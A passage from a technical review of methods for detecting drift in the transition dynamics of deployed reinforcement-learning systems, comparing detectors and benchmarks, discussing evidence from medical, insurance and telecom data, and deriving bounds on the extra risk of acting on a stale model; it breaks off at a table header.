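Another common score is the disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on different random samples of the same log. Their predictions tend to agree where the log has plenty of data and to diverge elsewhere. But the score compares only the predictions with each other, not with the observed outcome. When the junction wears, every network still predicts a slip probability of about 0.02, so disagreement stays low. Disagreement reveals drift only indirectly, if the drift carries the system into states that are rare in the log.

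The *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the observed next state with the predictions of an ensemble of neural networks. Each network predicts a normal distribution for the next state, and the detector draws samples from all of these distributions. The score is the squared distance from the observed state to the nearest sample, so it is low whenever that state was plausible under at least one network's distribution.

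This suits changes that produce outcomes to which the old model gave almost no probability, but it is less suitable when familiar outcomes become more frequent. If a similar detector drew 100 samples from a model with a slip probability of 0.02, at least one would be a slip 87 per cent of the time, and a real slip would then score zero. The share of crossings with a score above zero would rise from 0.27 per cent on the sound floor to 0.66 per cent on the worn one. The detector would give a score of zero to most of the slips that count as evidence in a likelihood-ratio test.

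### One network for each regime

Model-Based RL Context Detection (MBCD), developed by Alegre and colleagues, detects drift with a multivariate version of CUSUM. It maintains a library of neural networks, one for each regime, or set of conditions, it has recognised. Each network predicts a joint distribution for the next state and the reward. The log-likelihood ratio of two regimes' predictions replaces the CUSUM score computed from known transition operators. When MBCD detects a qualitatively new regime, it adds a network to the library.

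The library also holds a policy for each regime. If a floor is wet every winter, the robot can return to its wet-floor policy as soon as the test detects those conditions, without relearning it. MBCD needs no training before deployment and no advance knowledge of the number of regimes. Alegre and colleagues report that it outperforms methods trained in advance to adapt quickly, especially when new conditions differ from those used in training.

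They also state that MBCD keeps CUSUM's bounds on delay and false alarms. Those bounds assume correct probabilities, but MBCD uses learned approximations. Suppose two regimes predict positions 4 centimetres apart with the same normal spread. If the current regime's network is wrong by 2 centimetres in the direction of the other regime, the average score rises to zero from its usual negative value, which normally prevents false alarms. Even a smaller error in that direction voids the formal guarantee. Like MASTER's tests, MBCD can also raise an alarm when only the rewards have changed.

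### What a conformal guarantee covers

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) offer a different kind of guarantee in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. Their detector uses an ensemble of *conditional variational autoencoders*. Each network compresses the next state into a short code and reconstructs it from that code, with the present state as an additional input. The reconstruction tends to be poor for transitions that were rare or absent in training.

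To calibrate the detector, engineers run the system in unchanged conditions for M steps and sort the M × N reconstruction errors from all N networks from smallest to largest. For a chosen value δ, the threshold is the error at position δ × M × N. In deployment, the detector flags a transition when all N errors are at or above the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ, so with δ = 0.05 the detector would flag 95 per cent of abnormal transitions.

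This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because the calibration data are all normal and contain no information about how large the errors will be after an unknown change. With δ = 0.05, the threshold lies at the fifth percentile of the normal errors. A single network would then flag 95 per cent of abnormal transitions, provided that their errors are at least as large as normal ones, but also 95 per cent of normal transitions. The guarantee would hold even for a change that had no effect on the errors. To flag only 5 per cent of normal transitions, engineers would have to set δ to 0.95, which would lower the guaranteed detection rate to 5 per cent.

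Using five networks reduces false positives, because the detector flags a transition only when all five errors reach the threshold. If the errors were independent, it would flag 77 per cent of normal transitions instead of 95. But this requirement also makes abnormal transitions harder to flag, and their guaranteed detection rate could fall to 75 per cent (1 − 5 × 0.05). Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and list this as a problem for future work.

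The method also needs a calibration set that represents normal operation, and it approximates the transition distribution with normal distributions. The networks condition only on the current state, so they account for actions only through the fixed policy, and a new policy can cause an alarm. The paper defines an abnormal transition as any departure from the expected next state, or from the most frequent one when states are discrete, so every slip at the junction counts as abnormal, even on the sound floor.

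The experiments use the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC) to measure how well the scores separate normal from changed conditions. This is the probability that a randomly chosen score from changed conditions is higher than a randomly chosen score from normal ones. It is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. Prashant and colleagues changed physical parameters such as gravity, mass and wind in four simulated tasks. Their detector's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.86, against 0.63 to 0.85 for PEDM. Some changes were extreme. In the pendulum task, gravity could be anywhere from 0.1 to 50, compared with 10 in training, and neither detector's AUROC exceeded 0.70.

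### Nine faults on a simulated lander

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) made a more detailed comparison of eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with three engines. At each step, the policy fires one engine or none. The state consists of eight numbers that describe the spacecraft's position, velocity, tilt, rotation and whether each leg is touching the ground.

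The researchers fitted every detector to 30 normal flights and then tested it on 20 flights for each of nine kinds of change. Each flight lasted up to 500 steps, with the change at step 166. If a detector never raised an alarm, they recorded the maximum delay of 334 steps. The averages over all nine changes were as follows:

| Detector | What it scores | Mean AUROC | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
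| PEDM | Distance from the next state to the nearest predicted sample | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Unusual averages, spreads and trends in a recent window | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | How rare the state was in normal flights | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of the networks' predictions | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the input from a compressed code | 0.705 | 130.3 |
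| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the normal average, scaled by normal variation | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast neighbouring trajectories separate | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from a normal reference value | 0.495 | 145.5 |

Results differ widely between the changes, which the averages don't show. For each change, the next table gives the detector with the highest AUROC and the one with the shortest delay.

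| Change | What happens | Highest AUROC | Its delay | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors affect every reading | 0.999 (time-series features) | 0.1 | 0.1 (same detector) |
| Sensor dropout | Readings fall to zero at random | 0.998 (time-series features) | 0.9 | 0.9 (same detector) |
| Correlation break | Some readings appear in the wrong order | 0.999 (time-series features) | 0.0 | 0.0 (same detector) |
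| Regime switch | All readings shift and vary more | 0.997 (kernel density) | 0.0 | 0.0 (Mahalanobis, AUROC 0.981) |
| Observation delay | Readings arrive several steps late | 0.697 (PEDM) | 322.8 | 72.6 (time-series features, 0.533) |
| Stuck actuator | The lander often repeats an old engine command | 0.919 (kernel density) | 45.3 | 32.1 (Mahalanobis, 0.889) |
| Dynamics scaling | Every change of state is larger than normal | 0.927 (PEDM) | 297.3 | 26.9 (time-series features, 0.899) |
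| Action-conditioned dynamics | Changes of state are larger only when the main engine fires | 0.636 (PEDM) | 334.0 | 145.9 (CUSUM, 0.470) |
| Gradual drift | The scaling grows over 200 steps | 0.869 (PEDM) | 326.1 | 81.3 (time-series features, 0.799) |

The four changes that are easiest to detect do not alter the transition operator. The researchers flew the lander normally and altered the recorded observations afterwards. Even the "regime switch" is only a shift in the readings. The near-perfect results therefore apply to sensor faults, and only the last four rows are relevant to drift.

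Among those four, the result for the stuck actuator needs careful interpretation. The log records the command the policy gave, not the one the engine carried out. Kernel density does well because the lander soon reaches unusual states, which alone are not evidence that the transitions have changed.

The result for dynamics scaling also depends on a very large change. Mittag and colleagues repeated the test with PEDM at several severities, and the AUROC of 0.927 is for changes of state 2.2 times their normal size. When the changes were only 15 per cent larger than normal, the AUROC was 0.608.

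### Why changes tied to one action are hard

A detector like PEDM, which predicts the next state from the action, should have an advantage when the dynamics depend on the action. PEDM does rank first, but its AUROC is only 0.636, and it raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights.

Part of the reason is dilution. The AUROC pools all steps after the change, while the fault affects only those on which the main engine fires. Let w be the share of affected steps and A the AUROC on those steps alone. If the other steps are indistinguishable from normal, the overall figure is

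wA + (1 − w)/2.

If PEDM separated the affected steps as well as it did when the scaling applied to every step, A would be 0.927, and an overall figure of 0.636 would mean that the main engine fired on about 32 per cent of steps. PEDM may therefore respond quite well to the abnormal transitions, and the overall figure may be lower because it also includes many normal ones.

A likelihood-ratio test for this fault avoids the dilution because steps that do not use the main engine score zero. Engineers who do not know which action will change can keep a separate score for each action, but they then have to run several tests at once. Continuous actions have no natural groups, so engineers also have to choose how to divide the range.

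### When normal flights look like drift

The AUROC figures in the two tables are corrected for a serious flaw in earlier comparisons. Prediction error often varies within a normal episode. Suppose the warehouse robot ends each mission by docking, which is harder to predict than rolling along an aisle. The average prediction error might rise from 1 centimetre in the aisle to 3 centimetres at the dock. If engineers introduce a fault halfway through the mission and compare errors before and after, the detector will seem to have found the fault even if the fault had no effect.

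Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, correct for rises in the score that also occur in a normal episode. They call the method a *matched-time* comparison and explain it with a 500-step episode that has a change at step 167. They run a second episode from the same random seed without the change, then compare the two episodes' scores at step 300, rather than comparing the changed episode's score with its scores from before step 167. Any rise that is normal at that stage of an episode appears in both runs.

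The researchers measure the size of the flaw by taking unchanged episodes, labeling the later part "changed", and calculating the AUROC, which should be 0.5. On LunarLander it was 0.812 for Lyapunov divergence and between 0.64 and 0.68 for five other detectors, including PEDM. With the matched-time comparison, the average AUROC of Lyapunov divergence over the nine real changes fell from 0.901 to 0.539, little better than chance, while PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

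The irreversibility paper tests fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each task. Eight of the detectors appeared to find a change in unchanged data. The flaw can also distort conclusions about why a detector works. In a pilot study with one policy and no matching, adding the action to the paper's new detector seemed to raise its AUROC by 0.09, but with matching and ten policies, the gain was 0.010. The paper suggests the gain is small because the policies almost always choose the same action in a given state, so the action adds little information.

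The matched-time comparison needs an unchanged copy of the robot, so it can be used to evaluate detectors but not to monitor a deployed robot. The nearest equivalent in deployment is to calibrate by stage of the episode. The new detector does this by subtracting the normal average for each time step and dividing by the normal standard deviation. Compared with a single calibration for all steps, this raised the AUROC by 0.009 and shortened the delay by about 16 steps. The method requires episodes to follow a similar timetable. If the warehouse robot sometimes waits two minutes at a door, it may be in the aisle at step 300 of one mission and at the dock at the same step of another, so engineers would have to calibrate by location instead.

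The detector was originally designed to compare a network that predicts the next state with another that works backwards from the next state to the present one. This two-network version had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen detectors, 0.958 against 0.917 for PEDM. But a version with only the forward network had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it. They attribute the improvement to calibration, the use of actions, and averaging scores over the last 20 steps.

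These averages are of little use for judging how well the detectors find drift in the transition operator. The researchers checked in advance which changes they could control reliably in each task, and only four qualified in all six tasks: sensor noise, sensor dropout, the regime switch and the stuck actuator. Three of these are sensor faults. Results varied widely for the changes in dynamics that did qualify. For action-conditioned dynamics in a simplified version of the video game Breakout, the new detector's AUROC was 0.89 and PEDM's was 0.60. For the same kind of change in a two-link pendulum task, no detector's AUROC exceeded 0.65. This change did not qualify on LunarLander because the triggering action made up less than 20 or more than 80 per cent of normal steps for at least one of the policies checked.

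### Thresholds and accumulated evidence

PEDM's average delay was 271.9 steps in the LunarLander benchmark but 12.5 in the six-task study. The six-task study's easier mix of changes explains some of the difference, but the alarm threshold also differed. In the benchmark, PEDM's threshold was the highest score in a set of held-out normal transitions. If that set contained 3,000 transitions, a new normal transition would exceed the threshold about once in 3,000 steps. Most of the other detectors used a percentile of the normal scores, which allows more frequent false alarms. The benchmark therefore does not compare the detectors' delays at equal false-alarm rates.

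The six-task study set almost every threshold at the 95th percentile. This makes the comparison fairer, but PEDM then raises a false alarm on about 5 per cent of normal steps. Random alarms at that rate would come about 20 steps after a change on average, so a delay of 12.5 steps is only a modest improvement on chance. A false alarm every 20 steps would also be too frequent for practical use in a system such as a warehouse robot.

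Neither threshold makes good use of the data, because each alarm depends on a single score. Sequential tests can combine many weak scores. To see how much this might help, suppose that the scores are independent and normally distributed, and that a change shifts their mean but not their variance. An AUROC of A then corresponds to a KL divergence of z² per step, where z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability A. The delay formula becomes

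ln(γ) / z².

PEDM's AUROC of 0.636 on action-conditioned dynamics gives a z of 0.348. With an ARL of 10,000 steps, the delay is 9.21/0.121, or about 76 steps, for a fault that the single-score threshold missed in every flight. For the 15 per cent scaling, with an AUROC of 0.608, the delay is about 123 steps. Real scores are skewed and similar from one step to the next, so actual delays would probably be longer. Even so, the calculation suggests that much of PEDM's poor performance comes from the alarm rule rather than the network.

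In the six-task study, averaging the new detector's scores over 20 steps instead of using one raised its AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 at medium severity, but increased the detection delay at the 95th-percentile threshold from 2.2 steps to 6.2. The study's CUSUM detector does poorly, but it adds up deviations in the state itself, not errors in the predicted transition. Neither study feeds PEDM's scores into a CUSUM test. MBCD comes closest, using likelihood ratios from learned networks, but neither comparison includes it.

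### Can simple statistics replace the network?

Some detectors do without a transition model. DEXTER, a method from 2024, calculates 794 statistics from each window of recent values. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduce these to two. For each state variable, their detector takes the last ten values and calculates

- their mean, and
- s × exp(−d/σ²), where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and the others, and s and σ are settings.

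An *isolation forest* then rates each pair of numbers by how quickly random splits separate it from the rest. The overall score is the average over all state variables.

The mean responds to lasting shifts, while the similarity measure responds to changes in short-term movement. The similarity measure can therefore detect a change that does not affect the mean. For example, the slow and fast automatic doors from the first section have the same average reading, but in a ten-minute window, the latest reading differs on average from 2.8 of the nine earlier readings for the slow door and from 4.5 for the fast door.

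DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train in one simulated robot task, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. Its accuracy depends on the kind of change. When Aljaafari and colleagues disturbed a simulated robot arm's transitions with noise that persisted from one step to the next, DEEDEE's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.87, while PEDM's was between 0.50 and 0.55. For severe changes in the arm's action strength, action noise, action offset and external forces, PEDM's AUROC was 0.95 to 0.99 and DEEDEE's was 0.65 to 0.72.

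These figures come from comparisons within each episode, where steps before the change count as normal and later steps as abnormal, so the flaw that the matched-time comparison removes could affect them. DEEDEE's results on the robot-arm task are suspicious. A detector that responds to the change itself should usually do better when the change is larger, while one whose score mainly reflects the stage of the episode would do about equally well at any size. DEEDEE's AUROC is the same for minor and severe versions of four of the five changes. For the other, altered action strength, it falls from 0.73 to 0.65 as the change becomes more severe, while PEDM's rises from 0.62 to 0.95.

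Window statistics perform nearly as well as PEDM in the matched-time comparisons, though with a different set of features. On LunarLander, the time-series detector's AUROC for dynamics scaling was within 0.03 of PEDM's. Over the four common changes in the six-task study, its average AUROC was 0.898, compared with 0.917 for PEDM.

Learned models can also require little computation. In the six-task study, a detector based on a single forward network's prediction error had an average AUROC of 0.911. It typically took about 4 seconds to train and 0.6 microseconds to score a transition, compared with 44 seconds and 222 microseconds for PEDM. Because the network takes the action into account, this detector is also less likely than window statistics to flag a new policy as drift, provided the training data cover the situations the new policy leads to.

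## What has been found in data from deployed systems?

The researchers who tested PEDM and competing methods introduced the faults themselves, so they knew the exact step at which each change began. Companies and hospitals rarely know this. Two studies found changes in sequences of real events, and others provide indirect evidence, but none measures the delay between a known change in transitions and its detection.

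### Activity messages for medical interns

The 2018 Intern Health Study examined whether phone messages could keep trainee doctors in the United States active. Each week for 26 weeks, every intern had a one-in-four chance of receiving messages that encouraged physical activity, while a wearable device recorded steps and sleep. In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) used a new test, designed for past records, to look for changes in these data.

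The test compares *optimal Q-functions*. Q(s, a) is the total reward that a system can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. For each candidate change point u in a record that runs from T₀ to T, the test

1. estimates one Q-function from the data before u and another from the data after it;
2. averages the absolute difference between them over the recorded states and actions;
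3. multiplies this average by √[(u − T₀)(T − u)] / (T − T₀), which gives less weight to candidates near either end, where one of the estimates rests on little data.

The largest product is the test statistic. To find out how large it could be by chance, the researchers multiply the prediction errors by random numbers and recalculate the statistic many times. To locate the latest change, they test the most recent stretch of the record, then longer and longer stretches. When a stretch first fails the test, they place the change at the start of the previous one.

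A change in the Q-function can come from the transitions or the rewards, and the test does not distinguish between them. It can also miss a change in transitions. Suppose the slip probability at the warehouse junction rises from 0.02 to 0.05, while a new recovery team cuts the time lost per slip from 30 minutes to 12. The expected loss per crossing stays at 0.6 minutes, so a Q-function based only on lost time does not change, although the risk of a slip during a mission has more than doubled. Li and colleagues leave a test of the transitions themselves to future work.

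In their main simulations, 25 or 100 subjects each contributed 100 time steps, with a change at step 50. The test kept false positives near the intended 5 per cent. Its power grew with the number of subjects and the amount of data from before the change, and was lower for gradual changes than for sudden ones. Another simulation resembled the intern study and changed only the transitions, at step 25 of 50. The estimated change points clustered around step 30. The test rejected too often on the stretch that began exactly at the change, because the first few states after it still reflected the old conditions. Because the stretches grew five steps at a time, each early rejection put the estimate five steps late.

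Li and colleagues searched the first 22 weeks of data from the real interns for changes, using step counts as the reward. They placed the latest change at about week 16 for 141 interns in emergency medicine and at about week 17 for 211 in pediatrics. The pediatrics data also suggested an earlier change, followed by a return to conditions like those at the start. They found no change among 125 interns in family practice.

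Because messages were assigned at random, weeks with and without them occur throughout the data, so the study avoids the problem of actions that a policy has stopped taking. But nobody recorded an event that could confirm the dates. The drift may have occurred because interns got used to the messages and stopped responding. If so, including the number of messages already received in the state might have removed it.

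Li and colleagues checked whether the detected changes mattered for decisions. Using data from the last four weeks, they estimated that in emergency medicine, a policy learned only from data after the change would produce about 130 to 170 more steps a day than one learned from all 22 weeks. In pediatrics, it would produce about 40 to 110 fewer, perhaps because the older data were relevant again. These estimates are consistent with the detected changes, but they are not independent evidence of when anything changed.

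### Software releases in insurance claims

Business software often logs each case as a sequence of steps, such as lodging a claim, checking an invoice and making a payment. Each move from one recorded step to the next is a transition. Maaradji, Dumas and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Sudden and Gradual Drifts in Business Processes from Execution Traces*, look for changes in the frequencies of whole sequences. They first group sequences that differ only in the order of steps that can run in parallel. Then they compare the latest w cases with the previous w using a chi-square test, which checks whether two sets of frequencies differ by more than chance would explain. The method reports a drift if the p-value stays below 0.05 for about w/3 cases in a row. It increases w when the sequences become more varied and decreases it when they become less varied.

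In 4,509 motor claims that a large Australian insurer handled over 13 months, the method found three sudden drifts, at claims 1,769, 1,911 and 3,763. A business analyst at the insurer matched them to one major and two minor releases of the claims software. Among other changes, the releases replaced a manual invoice check with an automatic one. In 2,577 claims from another of the insurer's brands, the method found one gradual drift, between claims 1,145 and 2,253. The analyst matched it to a trial that required customers to use the insurer's preferred repairers, at first only for selected claims. A competing method placed a drift between claims 328 and 650, where the analyst knew of no change.

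This is good evidence that a statistical test can find real changes in how a process moves from step to step. However, the analyst explained the drifts after seeing the results, which makes a match easier to find. Nobody listed the changes beforehand, so the number the method missed is unknown. Maaradji and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two real logs and one expert.

The reported delays run from the point where the method places the drift, not from the release date. Part of the delay comes from the method's settings. At the first drift, the window held 131 claims, so the p-value had to stay low for about 44 claims in a row, or about four days at the log's average rate.

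Software releases can add or remove whole steps, but a worn floor only makes a familiar outcome more frequent. Maaradji and colleagues also tested their method on 72 artificial logs, and it did worst when only the frequencies of existing branches changed. With windows that started at 100 cases, it often flagged chance variation as drift, but windows of 200 cases largely solved this. A change in the mix of cases can also cause an alarm. If a hailstorm brings in many simple claims, short sequences become more common even though staff handle each type of claim as before.

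### Indirect evidence from hospital records

Studies of predictors that have lost accuracy are only indirect evidence, because a predictor can fail without any change in the transition operator. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, studied models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at least six hours before it begins. Epic's and Dascena's commercial models are not public, so the researchers built their own from the lists of inputs that the two companies had published. Epic's list has more than 40 inputs, including diagnoses, medication and laboratory results. Dascena's has six vital signs and the patient's age.

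Yang and colleagues trained the models on one hospital's intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, then tested them on later patients. The table gives the AUC, which is the same measure as the AUROC used for drift detectors. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Inputs and model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
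| Epic without diagnosis codes, neural network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Dascena, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Dascena, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The steepest fall occurred because the hospital switched in October 2015 from one international system of diagnosis codes, ICD-9, to its successor, ICD-10, whose codes the network had never seen. A network without any diagnosis codes scored about 0.15 higher in the last period. When the researchers trained the network on patients from all years, including the codes raised its score only from 0.783 to 0.787. In the taxonomy of Wibowo and colleagues, the switch is a change in the observations, because it did not alter how patients' illnesses developed.

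The researchers also found that staff took fewer microbiology samples in the first ten hours of intensive care, while the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. The standard definition dates sepsis partly by when clinicians order antibiotics and cultures, so recorded onset can move later even if the disease progresses as before. Clinical sources suggested that hospital acquisitions had changed the patient population, which might explain the change in sampling.

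So most of the fall from 0.729 to 0.525 reflects changes in record-keeping. The decline that remains without diagnosis codes, from 0.716 to 0.671, might include a real change in how patients' conditions develop, but the study cannot separate this from the change in sampling. Its three-year averages are too coarse to show how soon a monitor could have detected the new codes, because the 2014–2016 figure combines 21 months before the switch with 15 months after it. Yang and colleagues add that their results do not directly describe the commercial products, and that hospitals might retrain their models.

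### A telecom index tested only in simulation

Ameur, Brik and Ksentini, in *Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks*, propose a monitor for reinforcement-learning systems that divide radio capacity among services. Their *Composite Drift Index* gives equal weight to three scores:

- how far performance measures such as throughput and delay have moved from a reference set;
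- how far the frequencies of states and actions have moved;
- how much the controller's uncertainty about its own outputs has changed.

The third score counts only at regular intervals or when one of the first two passes its threshold.

Ameur and colleagues tested the index on a simulated network with drift they introduced themselves. The index classified conditions correctly about 91 per cent of the time and rose soon after a sudden change, but they report no average delay.

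The index would also be hard to interpret on a live network. Its second score compares only how often each state and action occurs, which is not a reliable sign that the transition operator has changed. The method updates its reference data whenever it detects no drift, so slow wear can become part of the reference before the index reaches its threshold, as it can when successive 500-crossing windows are compared.

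### Outcomes that arrive late

The delays calculated for the junction assume that the detector receives each outcome immediately. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes fields where this is impossible. A bank may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains, days or weeks later. Some clinical outcomes take months or years. Financial institutions must also complete quality checks before they can deploy a change, which adds to the delay, and six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation.

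A faster test cannot shorten the wait for outcome reports. Suppose the warehouse has no slip sensor, so engineers learn of slips only when customers report damaged goods. Half of the reports arrive within 10 days and the rest within 30. At ten missions a day, the 566 crossings needed to detect the worn floor take about 11 days. If engineers wait the full 30 days before scoring each crossing, the total delay is about 41 days.

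Engineers might try to save time by scoring crossings after 10 days and treating those without a report as safe. The recorded slip rate on the worn floor would then be 0.025. A CUSUM test that compares 0.02 with 0.05 gains evidence of a change, on average, only when the recorded rate is above 0.033, so it would probably not raise an alarm for a very long time. The test fails because it compares complete old records with incomplete new ones. If engineers also count only the reports that arrived within 10 days in the old records, the test compares 0.01 with 0.025. Detection then takes about 1,150 crossings, or 23 days, plus the 10-day wait. This total of 33 days is shorter than waiting for every report, even though the monitor uses only half of the reports.

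The insurance logs have a similar lag. Maaradji and colleagues' method adds a claim to its window only when the claim is complete. In the second log, the average claim took 91 days before the drift and 26 days after it. A change in the first step of a claim could therefore go undetected for months, and the first affected claims to finish would mostly be the quick ones.

Many companies monitor a model's inputs while they wait for outcomes. Solozobov tested this approach by adding drift to about 590,000 real card transactions and simulating waits of 30 to 180 days. A combination of indirect indicators always detected drift that altered the inputs. It missed changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes when the inputs looked the same, which no method that uses only inputs could detect.

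### Missing records and interventions

A small gap in the log can delay detection a long time if the missing records are mostly of the important events. Suppose the robot loses its record of a crossing after 40 per cent of slips, because the fall forces it to restart. Only 2 per cent of all crossings on the worn floor are missing, but the recorded slip rate rises from 0.012 to 0.031, instead of from 0.02 to 0.05, and the delay grows from 566 crossings to about 930. This assumes that engineers set the old rate from records with the same gap. If they used complete records, a test tuned to 0.05 would gain no evidence of the change on average.

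Interventions can hide drift too. Suppose staff notice the wear and spread grit on the junction, which keeps the slip rate at 0.02. If nobody logs the grit, the records contain no sign of wear, and the slip rate jumps to 0.05 when the grit runs out. Similarly, a bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent.

A deployed sepsis alarm could make its own predictions look less accurate or more accurate than they are. Early treatment prompted by the alarm may prevent the organ damage that would have confirmed the prediction. The alarm may also lead doctors to order antibiotics and cultures, which count toward the definition of sepsis. A change in the alarm's measured accuracy could therefore come from how clinicians respond to it. The Intern Health Study reduced this ambiguity by assigning messages at random and recording each one, but a hospital cannot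 withhold urgent treatment at random.

### The state of monitoring practice

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment, with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) combine the participants' views with a review of 87 papers. They find broad agreement that monitoring is necessary, but few established methods or standards. One participant said it is often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how."

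Rao and colleagues list drift detection and logging across distributed infrastructure as challenges, and how often to monitor as an open question. Data can also be hard to access because a model's developer, the company that hosts it and the company that uses it may each hold only part of the record, and privacy law or customer contracts may prevent them from sharing it. Their report concentrates on generative AI and collects opinions and published work, so it does not assess how well operators detect changed transitions. Ameur and colleagues say that the main telecom standards bodies encourage reinforcement learning but largely overlook its drift after deployment.

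In finance, Solozobov reports, the most common measure is the *Population Stability Index* (PSI), with a value above 0.2 usually treated as a significant shift. For old probabilities p and new ones q, it is

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p).

He points out that such rules of thumb have no known error rates. This one can also be insensitive to changes in rare events. At the junction, when the slip probability rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the PSI of the outcomes is only 0.028, and it does not reach 0.2 until the slip probability is about 0.12.

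## How much safety is lost by acting on a stale model?

The extra risk from acting on old probabilities depends on how wrong they are and how often the system relies on the wrong ones. For a short mission, a simple bound is close to the true extra risk. Over long horizons, the standard bounds become too loose to use unless they account for which states the system actually visits.

### The extra risk in one mission

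Suppose a robot follows the same policy on the real floor and inside its transition model, and the two next-state distributions are never more than η apart in total variation distance. The probability of an unsafe event over H steps then differs by at most Hη between the real floor and the model.

Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, prove this by comparing whole trajectories. Let d_t be the total variation distance between the real and the modelled distributions of everything that happens up to step t. Both trajectories start in the same state, so d_0 = 0. The policy chooses in the same way in both, so each step adds at most the error of one transition:

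d_t ≤ d_{t−1} + η.

After H steps the distance is at most Hη, so the probability of any single event, such as "at least one slip during the mission", changes by at most Hη.

At the warehouse junction, η is 0.03 and a mission has five crossings, so the bound allows the risk to rise by 0.15. The actual figures are:

| | Transition model (slip probability 0.02) | Worn floor (slip probability 0.05) |
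|---|---|---|
| Risk per mission | 1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096 | 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226 |
| Against the limit of 0.15 | Margin of 0.054 | Shortfall of 0.076 |

The risk rises by 0.130, more than twice the original margin. The delay formula gives 113 missions before an alarm. About 26 of those missions would include a slip, while the model predicts 11 and the warehouse's limit permits 17.

Part of the gap between 0.130 and 0.15 comes from double counting. The recursion adds 0.03 for the second crossing even in missions where the first has already gone differently. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by tracking the *overlap* of the two distributions, which is the probability they have in common. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − η of the overlap, so the difference in risk after H steps is at most

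1 − (1 − η)^H,

or 0.141 for the five crossings. This would be exact if the model had predicted no slips at all. In fact it predicts some, and a few of the missions with an extra slip would have had one anyway.

Double counting matters more on long missions. With 50 crossings, Hη is 1.5, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1, while the overlap bound is 0.78. The true rise in the probability of a slip is only 0.29, because the model already predicts a slip in 64 per cent of such missions.

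Steps at which the model is right add nothing. If a mission has 100 decisions and five of them are crossings, the bound is still 0.15. Errors that fade can also add up to a limited total on a long mission. Rabiei and colleagues trained a policy for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, on a simplified model in which the aircraft takes up any commanded pitch angle at once. In a fuller simulation the aircraft lags behind the command, and the error at each step is at most proportional to the average lag. If the lag shrinks by a factor α per step and each change of command adds at most β times its size, the total extra risk is at most

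L(e₀ + βD) / (1 − α),

where e₀ is the initial lag, D limits the total change in the commands, and L is the error per unit of lag. The number of steps matters only if the commands keep changing.

The researchers ran the fuller simulation with controllers of different speed and damping, from 100 starting points each. The drone left its safe region only with controllers that were both slow and poorly damped, which also had the largest lags. This supports the direction of the bound, but the paper does not compare the measured failure rates with the bound's numerical value. The mismatch came from simplification, but the argument applies whatever the cause. A motor that responds more slowly with age would increase the lag in the same way.

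### Discounted value and the simulation lemma

Many systems have no fixed mission length, so designers score them by *discounted value*, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits the error in this value. If the rewards are exact and the transitions are off by at most η, the value of a fixed policy is off by at most

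γη / (1 − γ)².

The bound contains the square of 1/(1 − γ) because a wrong transition can lose all the reward that would have followed, up to 1/(1 − γ), and the lemma counts such an error at every step. With η = 0.03, the bound is 297 on a scale whose maximum is 100.

Operators usually care more about how much worse the policy computed from the stale model is than the best policy for the current floor. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the error for a fixed policy. The lemma's bound on the loss is therefore 594, although no policy can lose more than 100.

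The cause is the double counting that spoils Hη on long missions. An error of 0.03 per step adds up to more than the whole probability after 34 steps, but the lemma keeps adding. With the overlap in its place, Lobel and Parr obtain

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − η)),

which is 74.8 in this case. The table compares the two bounds for a discount factor of 0.99.

| Error per step (η) | Simulation lemma, fixed policy | Overlap bound, fixed policy | Overlap bound doubled, optimised policy |
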